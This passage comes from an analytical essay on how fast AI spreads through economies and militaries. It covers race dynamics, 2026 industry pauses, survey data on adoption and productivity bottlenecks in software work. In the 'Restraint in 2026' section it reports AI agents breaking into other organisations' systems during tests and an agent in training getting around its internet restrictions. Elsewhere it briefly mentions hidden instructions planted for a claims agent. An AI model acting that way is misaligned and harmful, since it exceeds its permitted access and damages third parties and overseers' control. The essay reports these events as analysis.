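*Against racing to AGI* adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, whether China races depends partly on whether America does, and America can cause China to race by acting on the belief that China will race anyway.

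### Whether high stakes produce fast adoption

Even a player desperate to adopt may be slow to do it, and a game in which adoption takes effect at once leaves out this delay. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses old technology even though the enormous losses from not modernising have become apparent. But a country has only one air traffic control system, and no rival takes over its airspace when the equipment gets old. The example therefore shows that large losses were not enough to make an institution modernise when it had no competitors, whereas the race argument is about players that do.

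Armed forces are a better test, because they do have rivals and their failures can be fatal. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, explains differences in how they adopt major innovations by how much money an innovation requires and how far an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies built around battleships to reorganise around aircraft. Britain pioneered the carrier, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use it better. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet some long-established militant groups never took it up, which Horowitz attributes to their settled ways of operating.

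By this reasoning, the speed at which armies adopt superintelligence would depend on how much of the reorganisation the AI could do for them. Few staff used the Pentagon's chatbot platform in its early months, until the rules became clear, which suggests that an army with plenty of money and a strong rival can still be slow to start. According to Horowitz, states that can't or won't adopt an innovation may also ally with a country that has it, look for a way to counter it, or stay neutral. The two-player game leaves out these options. A small country might refuse superintelligence and rely on an ally's, much as many countries without nuclear weapons rely on American ones.

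Another political scientist, Jeffrey Ding, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that which powers rise depends more on how widely they spread general-purpose technologies than on who invents them or dominates the newest industry. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States, helped by a broad supply of mechanical engineers, spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries and became the leading economy. A century later Japan was strong in consumer electronics and computer chips, while the United States made wider use of computers.

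Ding's history gives advocates of racing some support, since it implies that adoption matters a great deal to national power. But it also counts against them, because the countries that gained most already had the right schools and engineers, and their advantage took decades to develop. If superintelligence follows the same pattern, building it a year before anyone else would matter less than having an economy ready to use it. A system that could train or replace the engineers would break the pattern, but we can't tell from history whether any system will do so.

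### New firms and surrendered decisions

An economics blog suggested in reply to Citadel Securities that AI may spread even if slow organisations don't change, if new firms take their customers. That is most likely in software and other industries where a new firm needs little equipment and no permission to operate.

New firms would still take time to replace old ones. If new firms start with 2% of a market and the ratio of their sales to the old firms' sales doubles every year, they would reach half the market in about five and a half years. If the ratio quadruples every year, they would take a little under three. Both are much faster than electrification but slower than a takeoff measured in months. New entrants also cannot replace the courts, the tax office or the FDA, because nobody can set up a rival to them.

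Competition can also push organisations to let an AI make decisions, not just give advice. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. As AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute, firms that insist on human decisions lose to firms that don't, and states face similar pressure from other states. Humans could then lose most of their influence without any AI seizing power or anyone choosing that outcome.

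This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between consulting AI and handing decisions to it. If a human approval step makes a trading firm miss every good trade, professional caution may not keep that step in place for long. The pressure to remove it is weaker where customers or courts insist on a responsible person, as in medicine, and a law that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of keeping humans in charge. Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not measure how fast firms respond to them. Because the process they describe is gradual, it better supports the claim that refusal would be hard to keep up than the claim that adoption would be quick.

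### Restraint in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he replied. Fudenberg and Koh report in *Racing to Ruin* that Amodei said he would prefer this too, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers describe the game in which each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same.

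Events the next month supported the race argument. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

By the summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had since paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached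 three organisations during tests. The company announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

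The September pause is the most relevant to adoption because it covered use as well as development. The AI Futures Project expects laboratories to be the fastest adopters of their own systems, but one of them stopped using its best models for many tasks while its rivals were free to continue. The company evidently thought the risk to itself was worse than falling a little behind. That fits the version of the game in which each adopter bears its own risk, since an AI company whose agents attack other firms faces lawsuits and regulators.

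A company that pauses for a few weeks, however, gives up far less than one that forgoes superintelligence. OpenAI restarted its largest run in August and said in September that it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses are good evidence that competition doesn't override every safety concern, but we can't infer much from them about what a company would do if it thought a month's delay would make it lose everything.

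On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, as the news agency ANI reported. The other two steps need competitors or governments to agree. Fudenberg and Koh note that Hassabis and Elon Musk also voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

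President Trump declined to slow down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The Associated Press reported on 29 September that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His position makes the premise about agreements more plausible, since a treaty would need the American government's support. Companies could still restrain themselves, although each would have to worry about competitors that did not.

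A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel could help stop an accident from turning into a conflict, and regular talks might build some of the trust that mutual restraint requires. But exchanging accident reports doesn't let either government check whether the other has stopped training or using a system, and restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models depends heavily on being able to see this.

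## How fast people and firms have taken up AI so far

ChatGPT has been available since November 2022, long enough for surveys to show how fast people take up AI under ordinary conditions, but the published figures vary widely. In September 2025, the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that roughly 10% of American firms used AI, while a survey of small-business owners in August 2026 put the figure at 86%. Most of the gap comes from whom the surveyors asked and what they counted.

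### Use by individuals

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the longest detailed series on American adults. Every quarter since August 2024, they have asked a nationally representative online sample of people aged 18 to 64 about generative AI. The first survey found the 40% mentioned earlier. Their paper *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reported 45% adoption by late 2024, and *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (2025) reported 54.6%, up 10 points in twelve months.

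These figures include anyone who uses a chatbot at home. The survey's results for work are lower. The St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share of employed people who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of all work hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of hours they said it saved them rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

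Dividing assisted hours by weekly users gives a rough measure of how much each one uses AI. If users work average hours, AI helped them with about 14.5% of their working time in 2024 and 16% in 2026. The 2026 share is a little over six hours in a forty-hour week. About three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours therefore came from new users, and a quarter from existing users doing more. The 4.1% is higher than the 0.5% to 3.5% that the same economists first estimated for August 2024. Both describe the same quarter, so the difference must come from the method. Comparing the old range with the latest figure would therefore exaggerate the growth.

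The polling company Gallup asks randomly sampled employees aged 18 and over how often they use AI in their job. In 2023, 21% said they used it at least a few times a year. Later results appear in Fortune (2026) for autumn 2025, in Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) for February 2026, and in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* for August.

| | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
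|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 46% | About 25% | 12% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use grew by a third in less than a year, while the number of people using AI at all grew by about 15%. Gallup found only 8% using it daily in mid-2025, so the daily share doubled in just over a year. Existing users seem to be increasing their use faster in Gallup's data than in the economists' series, though Gallup counts days of use, not hours. Use also varies widely by industry. In August 2026, 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% in the other seven industries.

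The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) breaks down Bick and his colleagues' survey by occupation and task. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But AI use reaches at least half of the people doing a task in fewer than 3% of job tasks.

### Use by firms

Allen (2026), in the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, considers the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey the best source on the share of American firms that use AI. The bureau contacts each of the 1.2 million businesses in its sample every twelve weeks. About 20,000 answered each fortnightly round in late 2025.

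From September 2023 the bureau asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The share that said yes rose by 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025. Allen reports this as 68% growth, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question to cover AI use "in any of its business functions". Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's reasons. Some owners didn't think of their business as producing goods or services, so they assumed the question didn't apply to them. Others answered no, then told the interviewer that they used AI for hiring or accounting. With the new wording, the share of firms reporting AI use nearly doubled, to about 18%. In manufacturing it rose to more than two and a half times its former level. The change improved the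 measurement but made the new figures incomparable with the old ones, so nobody can say how much use grew between September and December 2025.

On the broader question, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December to early May. Growth over that period came from firms with at least 20 employees, while use among smaller firms did not change significantly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Tran, 2026) gives a figure of 22% for the end of July.

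The bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, and their answers have been good forecasts. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 22% of firms surveyed between November 2025 and January 2026 expected to be using AI within six months, and the survey showed 22% adoption in July 2026. The think tank EIG notes that expected use also began to climb in August 2024, about six months before actual use began to rise faster. In July 2026, firms' answers implied a further rise of 3 percentage points by early 2027.

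Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to businesses, measures AI adoption from payments rather than surveys. It counts a firm as an adopter in any month in which the firm pays for an AI product. Ramp reports that 55.9% of its more than 85,000 American customers were using AI by this measure in September 2026, up 12.1 percentage points in a year. Payments are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but the count misses free tools and accounts that employees pay for themselves. Firms that choose a young financial technology company for their cards may well also be keener on new software than others. Ramp says in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own index doesn't support that, since at 12 points a year the remaining 44 points would take more than three and a half years even if growth never slowed.

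The New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) shows the fastest growth of any of the official surveys. Each August since 2024, the bank has asked firms in New York and northern New Jersey whether they used AI in the past six months. The share of service firms that did rose from 25% in 2024 to 40% in 2025 and 61% in 2026. The share of manufacturers rose from 16% to 26% to 51% over the same years.

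### Why the estimates differ so much

Weighting firms by size can greatly change the measured adoption rate, because most firms are tiny and most employees work for large ones. In the United States, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of these firms used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% with every firm counted equally, or 56% with firms weighted by number of employees.

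Allen thinks differences of this kind explain a considerable part of the gap between the Census result of 18% and a November 2025 Atlanta Fed survey, which found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms using AI. Weighting seems to explain a smaller part. When Bonney and colleagues weighted the Census responses by employment, the result rose from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points and leaves 46 to other causes.

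Survey estimates differ partly because "AI" is a broad term that includes older techniques such as voice recognition. In the Atlanta Fed survey, the figure fell from 78% to 54% when the question was about large language models. Estimates also depend on who answers. The Atlanta Fed asks senior executives, who may know more about the whole firm but may also feel pressure to report that they are using AI. The period covered matters too. A firm that tried a chatbot only in March counts as a user in August if the question covers six months, but not if it covers two weeks.

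Employers' and employees' answers about AI use are also hard to reconcile. In the Census survey, Bonney and colleagues separately asked firms whether their workers used AI for any task, and the firms that said yes had 41% of all employees. In Bick and his colleagues' survey of November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI on the job in the past week. For both to be right, about six in every seven employees at those firms would have to use AI weekly. That is implausible, because the New York Fed finds that a median of only 17% of workers use AI at service firms that have adopted it. The Census survey leaves out government employees, but they are too few to close the gap. Either many managers don't know that their staff use AI, or people who take online surveys use it more than their colleagues do.

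The highest adoption figures come from the groups least like the average firm. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) draws its 86% from a poll of 2,473 business owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. Only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The US Chamber of Commerce put adoption among small businesses at 66%, up from 23% in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026).

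| Share using AI | Who answered | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|
| About 10%, September 2025 | American firms (Allen) | Producing goods or services, last two weeks |
| 22%, July 2026 | American firms (Tran) | Any business function, last two weeks |
| 32%, winter 2025–26 | The same survey, weighted by employment (Bonney and colleagues) | Any business function, last two weeks |
| 39%, spring 2026 | Workers aged 18 to 64 (St. Louis Fed) | Generative AI for work, last week |
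| 53%, August 2026 | Employees (Gallup) | At work, a few times a year or more |
| 56%, September 2026 | No one; payments by Ramp's customers (Ramp) | Any payment for AI that month |
| 61%, August 2026 | Service firms around New York (New York Fed) | Business processes, past six months, beyond searching for information |
| 78%, November 2025 | Executives, weighted by employment (Allen) | Any AI at the firm |
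| 86%, August 2026 | Alumni of a training programme (The Tribune) | Any use by the business |

The share of work hours is lower than any of these, and it is more informative about how fast AI could change the economy.

### The pause of late 2025

In November 2025 adoption seemed to have stalled. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old Census question to estimate that the employment-weighted rate had fallen one percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at the largest businesses. It also cited a survey by Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues, in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. In Bick and his colleagues' tracker, daily use at work rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% a year later.

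Some of this was probably noise. If Hartley's figures are right, one user in five gave up AI within three months. Whether the tracker shows a flat year depends on the starting month. Allen reports from the same survey that daily use rose by 2.9 points, to 12%, in the year to November 2025. The daily share had therefore fallen by about three points between August and November 2024, about as much as it rose over the following year.

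Ramp's monthly reports from the same season show why it is risky to read much into small changes. *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put adoption at 44.8% for October, and *Business AI adoption flatlines* put it at 45% for November. Adoption then rose to 46.6% in December, the largest monthly increase since April.

There was probably some real slowdown as well, because several independent series weakened at about the same time. One was Gallup's, in which the total number of users was flat in the last quarter, according to TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?*. Any slowdown was brief, since Gallup's total then rose 7 points by August, the Census share rose 4 points by July, and Ramp's index passed 50% in March. Mint had allowed for a recovery, noting that the spread of computers in American homes also slowed in the late 1980s, before the boom of the 1990s.

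Ramp said in November that earlier model improvements had brought in a run of new AI customers but that the effect had faded, so another run would need better technology or something comparable. The recovery is consistent with that explanation. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying Anthropic rose from 16.7% to 43.8%, while OpenAI's share rose by only 4 points. A general loosening of habits or purchasing rules should have helped both companies. But Ramp changed how it detects payments to the two companies during the year, which may account for some of Anthropic's gain.

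### Fitting an S-curve

On the broader Census question, AI adoption was 18% in December 2025 and 22% at the end of July 2026. Fitting a logistic curve to these two figures gives a growth coefficient, r. If all firms will eventually adopt AI, the ratio of adopters to firms yet to adopt rose from 18/82, or 0.220, to 22/78, or 0.282, in eight months. The natural logarithm of 0.282/0.220 is about 0.25, and dividing that by two-thirds of a year gives an r of about 0.38 a year. At that rate, going from 10% to 90% adoption would take 4.4/0.38 years, or almost twelve years.

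A ceiling of 100% may be too high. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most firms that don't use AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. If more than half of the 78% of firms that weren't using it in July never do, the ceiling is below 61%. About half of the non-adopters in the New York Fed's survey gave a similar reason, and cost was among the reasons they cited least. Some non-adopters will change their minds as the software improves or their competitors use it.

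Small survey errors matter even more than the ceiling. The table shows the effect of a one-point error in each of the two results.

| Assumption | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | When adoption reaches 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% to 22%, ceiling 100% | 0.38 | 11.7 | 2035 |
| 18% to 22%, ceiling 60% | 0.45 | 9.7 | 2032 |
| 18% to 22%, ceiling 30% | 0.91 | 4.8 | 2027 |
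| 17% to 23%, ceiling 100% | 0.57 | 7.8 | 2032 |
| 19% to 21%, ceiling 100% | 0.19 | 23 | 2045 |

With 20,000 responses, a simple random sample would have a margin of error of only about half a point. Weighting makes the real margin larger, and the firms that don't reply may differ from those that do. The choice of starting month has a similar effect. Poets&Quants for Undergrads reports 17.7% for January and 21.7% for July, the same 4-point gain in six months instead of eight. That gives an r of 0.51 and fewer than nine years.

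A lower ceiling makes the curve look faster because less adoption remains. If the ceiling were 30%, adoption would be nearly complete by late 2027, but more than two-thirds of firms would still not be using AI.

The same calculation for the other series, again with a ceiling of 100%, gives a wide range.

| Series | Change | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted (St. Louis Fed) | 4.1% to 6.3%, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.26 | 17 |
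| Weekly use at work (St. Louis Fed) | 28.2% to 39.2%, same period | 0.28 | 16 |
| Firms, broader question (Tran) | 18% to 22%, eight months to July 2026 | 0.38 | 12 |
| Ramp's customers (Ramp) | 43.8% to 55.9%, year to September 2026 | 0.49 | 9 |
| Daily use at work (Gallup) | 8% to 16%, mid-2025 to August 2026 | 0.65 | 7 |
| Service firms around New York (New York Fed) | 25% to 61%, August 2024 to August 2026 | 0.77 | 6 |

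These are all faster than the electrification of American factories, which had a coefficient of about 0.15, and slower than hybrid corn in Iowa, at about 1. Respectable data could support a forecast of anywhere from six to seventeen years, but none of the series implies four decades or only a year or two. They are all for today's AI, though, and a much better system could change both the coefficient and the ceiling.

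None of the curves for firms measures how much those firms use AI. The Census counts a company once one department uses AI once in two weeks, and heavier use doesn't raise the count. Among the adopters in Bonney and colleagues' study, 57% used AI in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census Bureau's list. Spending varies far more. In September 2026, the median firm paying for AI on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee a month, less than the price of many single subscriptions, while the top 1% spent a median of $9,568, about 600 times as much. This partly supports the view that a few fast adopters are far ahead of the average, though the data don't measure what they get for the money.

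Newer firms also start using AI sooner. JPMorganChase, which tracks payments by small businesses, found that 10% of those in its 2025 cohort had paid for an AI service within six months. This fits the suggestion that AI may spread partly through new firms replacing old ones. However, the bank permanently counts a firm as an adopter after one payment, so its adoption rate can't fall even if firms stop paying for AI.

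### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

The best-known evidence for fast adoption is a chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call it the most misleading item in the debate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that a social network is of little use until a user's friends have joined, that Spotify was at first open only by invitation, and that Netflix started with a small catalogue and charged a subscription. Pokémon Go and Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, and Threads then turned out to be "something of a dud". Narayanan and Kapoor also say that ChatGPT had only reached 200 million users a year later, so its growth had slowed sharply.

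Analysts at the bank UBS estimated the 100 million figure from web traffic, and it referred to people who used ChatGPT at least once in January 2023. OpenAI reports weekly users, a stricter measure. It announced 100 million in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Growth slowed after the first rush, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the slowdown didn't last. Weekly users rose eightfold in those 23 months, doubling about every eight months.

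They are right that the chart doesn't measure diffusion in their sense. It reflects curiosity about a free website, and hardly anyone could have reorganized their work around it in two months. The later figures are better evidence of lasting use, because a weekly count soon excludes people who try ChatGPT and give up. But someone who asks it for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who works with it all day.

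### Thinking models and doctors

Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite statistic, that fewer than 1% of users used thinking models on a given day, also needs correcting. It comes from a post by Sam Altman in August 2025, just after the release of GPT-5. He gave the figure for free users and said it had risen to 7%. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, the share had risen from 7% to 24%. Free users had also had access to a reasoning model only since January, not for almost a year.

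Because most users don't pay, the average across all users before GPT-5 would still have been close to 1%, so the broader point about access and use still holds. But people who had chosen to pay were at least seven times as likely to use the models as those who hadn't.

The dispute over how many doctors use AI comes mostly from different denominators. The AI Futures Project's 76%, for clinical decisions, is a share of doctors who already used language models, while the American Medical Association's 12%, for second opinions on a diagnosis, is a share of all doctors surveyed. If about one in six doctors already used language models, 76% of them would be roughly 12% of all doctors, and the two results would agree. The share using language models may have been higher than one in six, since clinical decisions include choosing a drug or a dose as well as making a diagnosis.

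On this point Narayanan and Kapoor have the better evidence, though their figure covers only one use among many.

### Comparison with personal computers and the internet

Generative AI has reached people faster than earlier information technologies, counting from the first mass-market product. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a widely reported comparison in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI within two years, against 20% for personal computers within three. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that almost 53% of the population had adopted generative AI within three years, faster than either the personal computer or the internet. The lead is smaller at work. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* reports that generative AI is spreading about as rapidly as personal computers did in the 1980s.

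Narayanan and Kapoor object that these comparisons ignore how intensively people use each technology and the high price of a computer. Buying a computer showed serious intent, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free. AI also runs on the computers and internet connections that people bought during the earlier waves.

Comparing AI and computer use at equal intensity requires data on hours of use, but early computer surveys recorded only whether people used one. The economist Alan Krueger found from Census Bureau household surveys that 24.6% of American workers used a computer at work in 1984, three years after IBM launched its personal computer, and 37.4% in 1989. The share of workers using AI rose by a similar amount, from 28% to 39%, in less than two years.

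Comparing hours of use could reverse that result. By the spring of 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, workers used AI in 6.3% of their work hours. If the computer users of 1984 spent a quarter of their work hours on computers, computers were used in about 6% of all work hours, roughly the same share as AI at a similar age. If they spent half their hours on them, as typists or booking clerks might have, the share was about 12%, nearly twice that of AI. However, many of the people in Krueger's figures used terminals connected to mainframes, which firms had been installing since long before 1981, so some of that use belongs to an older technology.

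## Why use of AI is slow to raise output

American workers say generative AI saves them about 2.2% of work hours. If they used all that time to do more work of the same value, output would be about 2.2% higher than without AI. Even a gain of that size is hard to find in many companies' accounts. An AI tool usually speeds up one step of a process, and the company gains little until it has changed the other steps too.

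### One tool in a large company

An insurer might want an AI agent to settle small car claims. The agent would read the customer's description of the accident, look at photographs of the damage, check the policy and order a payment.

Before a company can use an AI product, its managers have to compare suppliers and find money in a budget that may have been settled months earlier. A better model makes the purchase easier to justify, but rapid progress also gives managers a reason to delay signing a three-year contract, since next year's product may be better and cheaper.

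Lawyers then check what the supplier may do with customers' records and whether the law lets a machine refuse a claim. Security staff ask what would happen if a customer hid instructions to the agent in a letter. A model that resists such tricks shortens their work, but a more capable agent may need a longer review because an agent that can do more unaided can also do more harm. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes banks that are holding back because they fear hacks or having to pay when an agent buys something the customer didn't want. Rob Hornby, joint head of the consulting firm AlixPartners, told Peck that anyone who might be liable "is just stopping the activity".

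Next, the agent needs data. The insurer may keep policies in one system, photographs in another and payments in a third that nobody has rewritten for thirty years. Better models help most at this step, because much of the work is programming. Amodei gave Patel the example of an old program that checks software before release and has to be rewritten to suit a new tool. He said the model can do the rewriting, but somebody has to tell it to. A better model helps less when the department that runs the payment system sees no reason to give an agent access.

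The claims handlers also need training. A good model takes less skill to instruct, but the handlers still have to learn where it goes wrong, and some of that knowledge goes out of date with each new version.

Redesigning the work is harder. If the agent reaches a decision in a minute but the file then waits nine days for a handler, the customer gets paid no sooner than before. Customers get paid sooner when simple claims skip the queue and handlers concentrate on disputed ones, but this changes the handlers' jobs and perhaps how many the insurer needs. A model can propose a new process, but managers and staff have to accept it. *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (van der Ceelen, 2026) reports on a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders in 25 countries. AI had sped up decisions and execution for 81% of them, but only 15% had redesigned jobs substantially or completely.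 At some organisations, employees worked faster but still went through the same approval procedures.

Finally, the insurer must decide how much the agent may pay out without human approval and who answers for its mistakes. In Deloitte's survey, 23% of organisations were unclear about who was responsible when an AI system caused harm. A better model should have a higher limit, but the insurer needs evidence that it is better. To be 95% confident that the agent makes a serious mistake in fewer than one claim in a thousand, the insurer needs about 3,000 claims in a row without a serious mistake. At 100 claims a day, that takes a month. Showing that the rate is below one in ten thousand takes ten months. The insurer can save time by testing the agent on old claims whose outcome it already knows.

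### When one step gets faster

Speeding up part of the work has the same limited effect on one person's job as on a whole project. If coding takes up 30% of a programmer's job and AI makes it ten times faster, 100 hours of work shrink to 73. The programmer works only 1.37 times as fast, and would work 1.43 times as fast if coding took no time.

This calculation assumes that the programmer can spend the 27 saved hours on whatever the job needs next. In a company that divides the work among people, the limit can be stricter. If programmers write ten times as many changes but their reviewers can check only as many as before, the number of reviewed changes doesn't rise.

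Speeding up one step can also add work to another. If reviewing took 20 of the original 100 hours, and AI-written code takes 50% longer to review, the job takes 83 hours instead of 73, and the programmer is only 1.2 times as fast as before.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that had already overcome many of the usual obstacles. The company sells customer-support software, employs several hundred engineers and pays for their AI coding tools without a spending limit. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

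The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Logs from the AI tools recorded when each developer started using them, so the researchers could compare each person's output before and after that date, and check it against the output of colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed when the order went out. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use, roughly doubling after nine months.

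AI may not have caused all of this. After adjusting for factors that affected everyone in a given month, He and colleagues estimate that AI had raised output about 1.5 times by April 2026. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

The models improved over the same months, so the slow climb may not be due to learning alone. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and reviewers regarded both as big advances in coding. He and colleagues tried to separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience but could not. Their method found as large an effect for a fictitious release in August 2025 as for the real ones. The ten months therefore don't cleanly measure how long people take to adapt, and both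 Patel and Amodei could cite the result as support.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older codebases was not statistically significant. The researchers connect this with an earlier trial in which experienced open-source developers worked 19% more slowly with AI on mature projects.

Code review became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew about 1.7-fold, only a little more than the number of reviewers, so careful review per reviewer hardly sped up. The company coped by approving more changes without comment and by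 using AI reviewers, which covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

Quality did not appear to fall, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But this test is coarse and would miss faults that build up slowly. The researchers also had no measure of what the extra code was worth to customers. They regard the company as close to a best case, so its results suggest what is possible in ten months rather than what is typical.

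### From code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 developers through to finished software. They combined public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI now may be using it privately.

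The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task alone.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
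| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The steep fall at the top of the table may mean little, because AI can write long-winded code, which makes lines of code a poor measure of work. The fall from 2.5 to 1.3 matters more, because it occurs between changes being ready for review and software being ready for users.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with fresh effort. If the earlier stage delivers A times as much and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

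G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which the next stage's output rises when the earlier stage delivers 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. Because σ is below 1, material and effort are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

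If θ is 0.5, for illustration, twice as much code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount. In practice, programmers who save time writing code can spend some of it on review and release, which would raise this limit. The model also implies that a modest improvement near the end of the process can raise final output more than a large one at the beginning.

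A 30% rise in releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more, so the researchers also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Many of the additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. Brian Elliott, of the workplace consulting firm Charter, told Peck that AI had sped up writing code but not working out what to do with it.

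GitHub and app stores also miss most of the software that companies write for their own use. This category may be growing quickly. In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents.

### Effects on earnings

The same survey covered 1,719 people in May and June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among those at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

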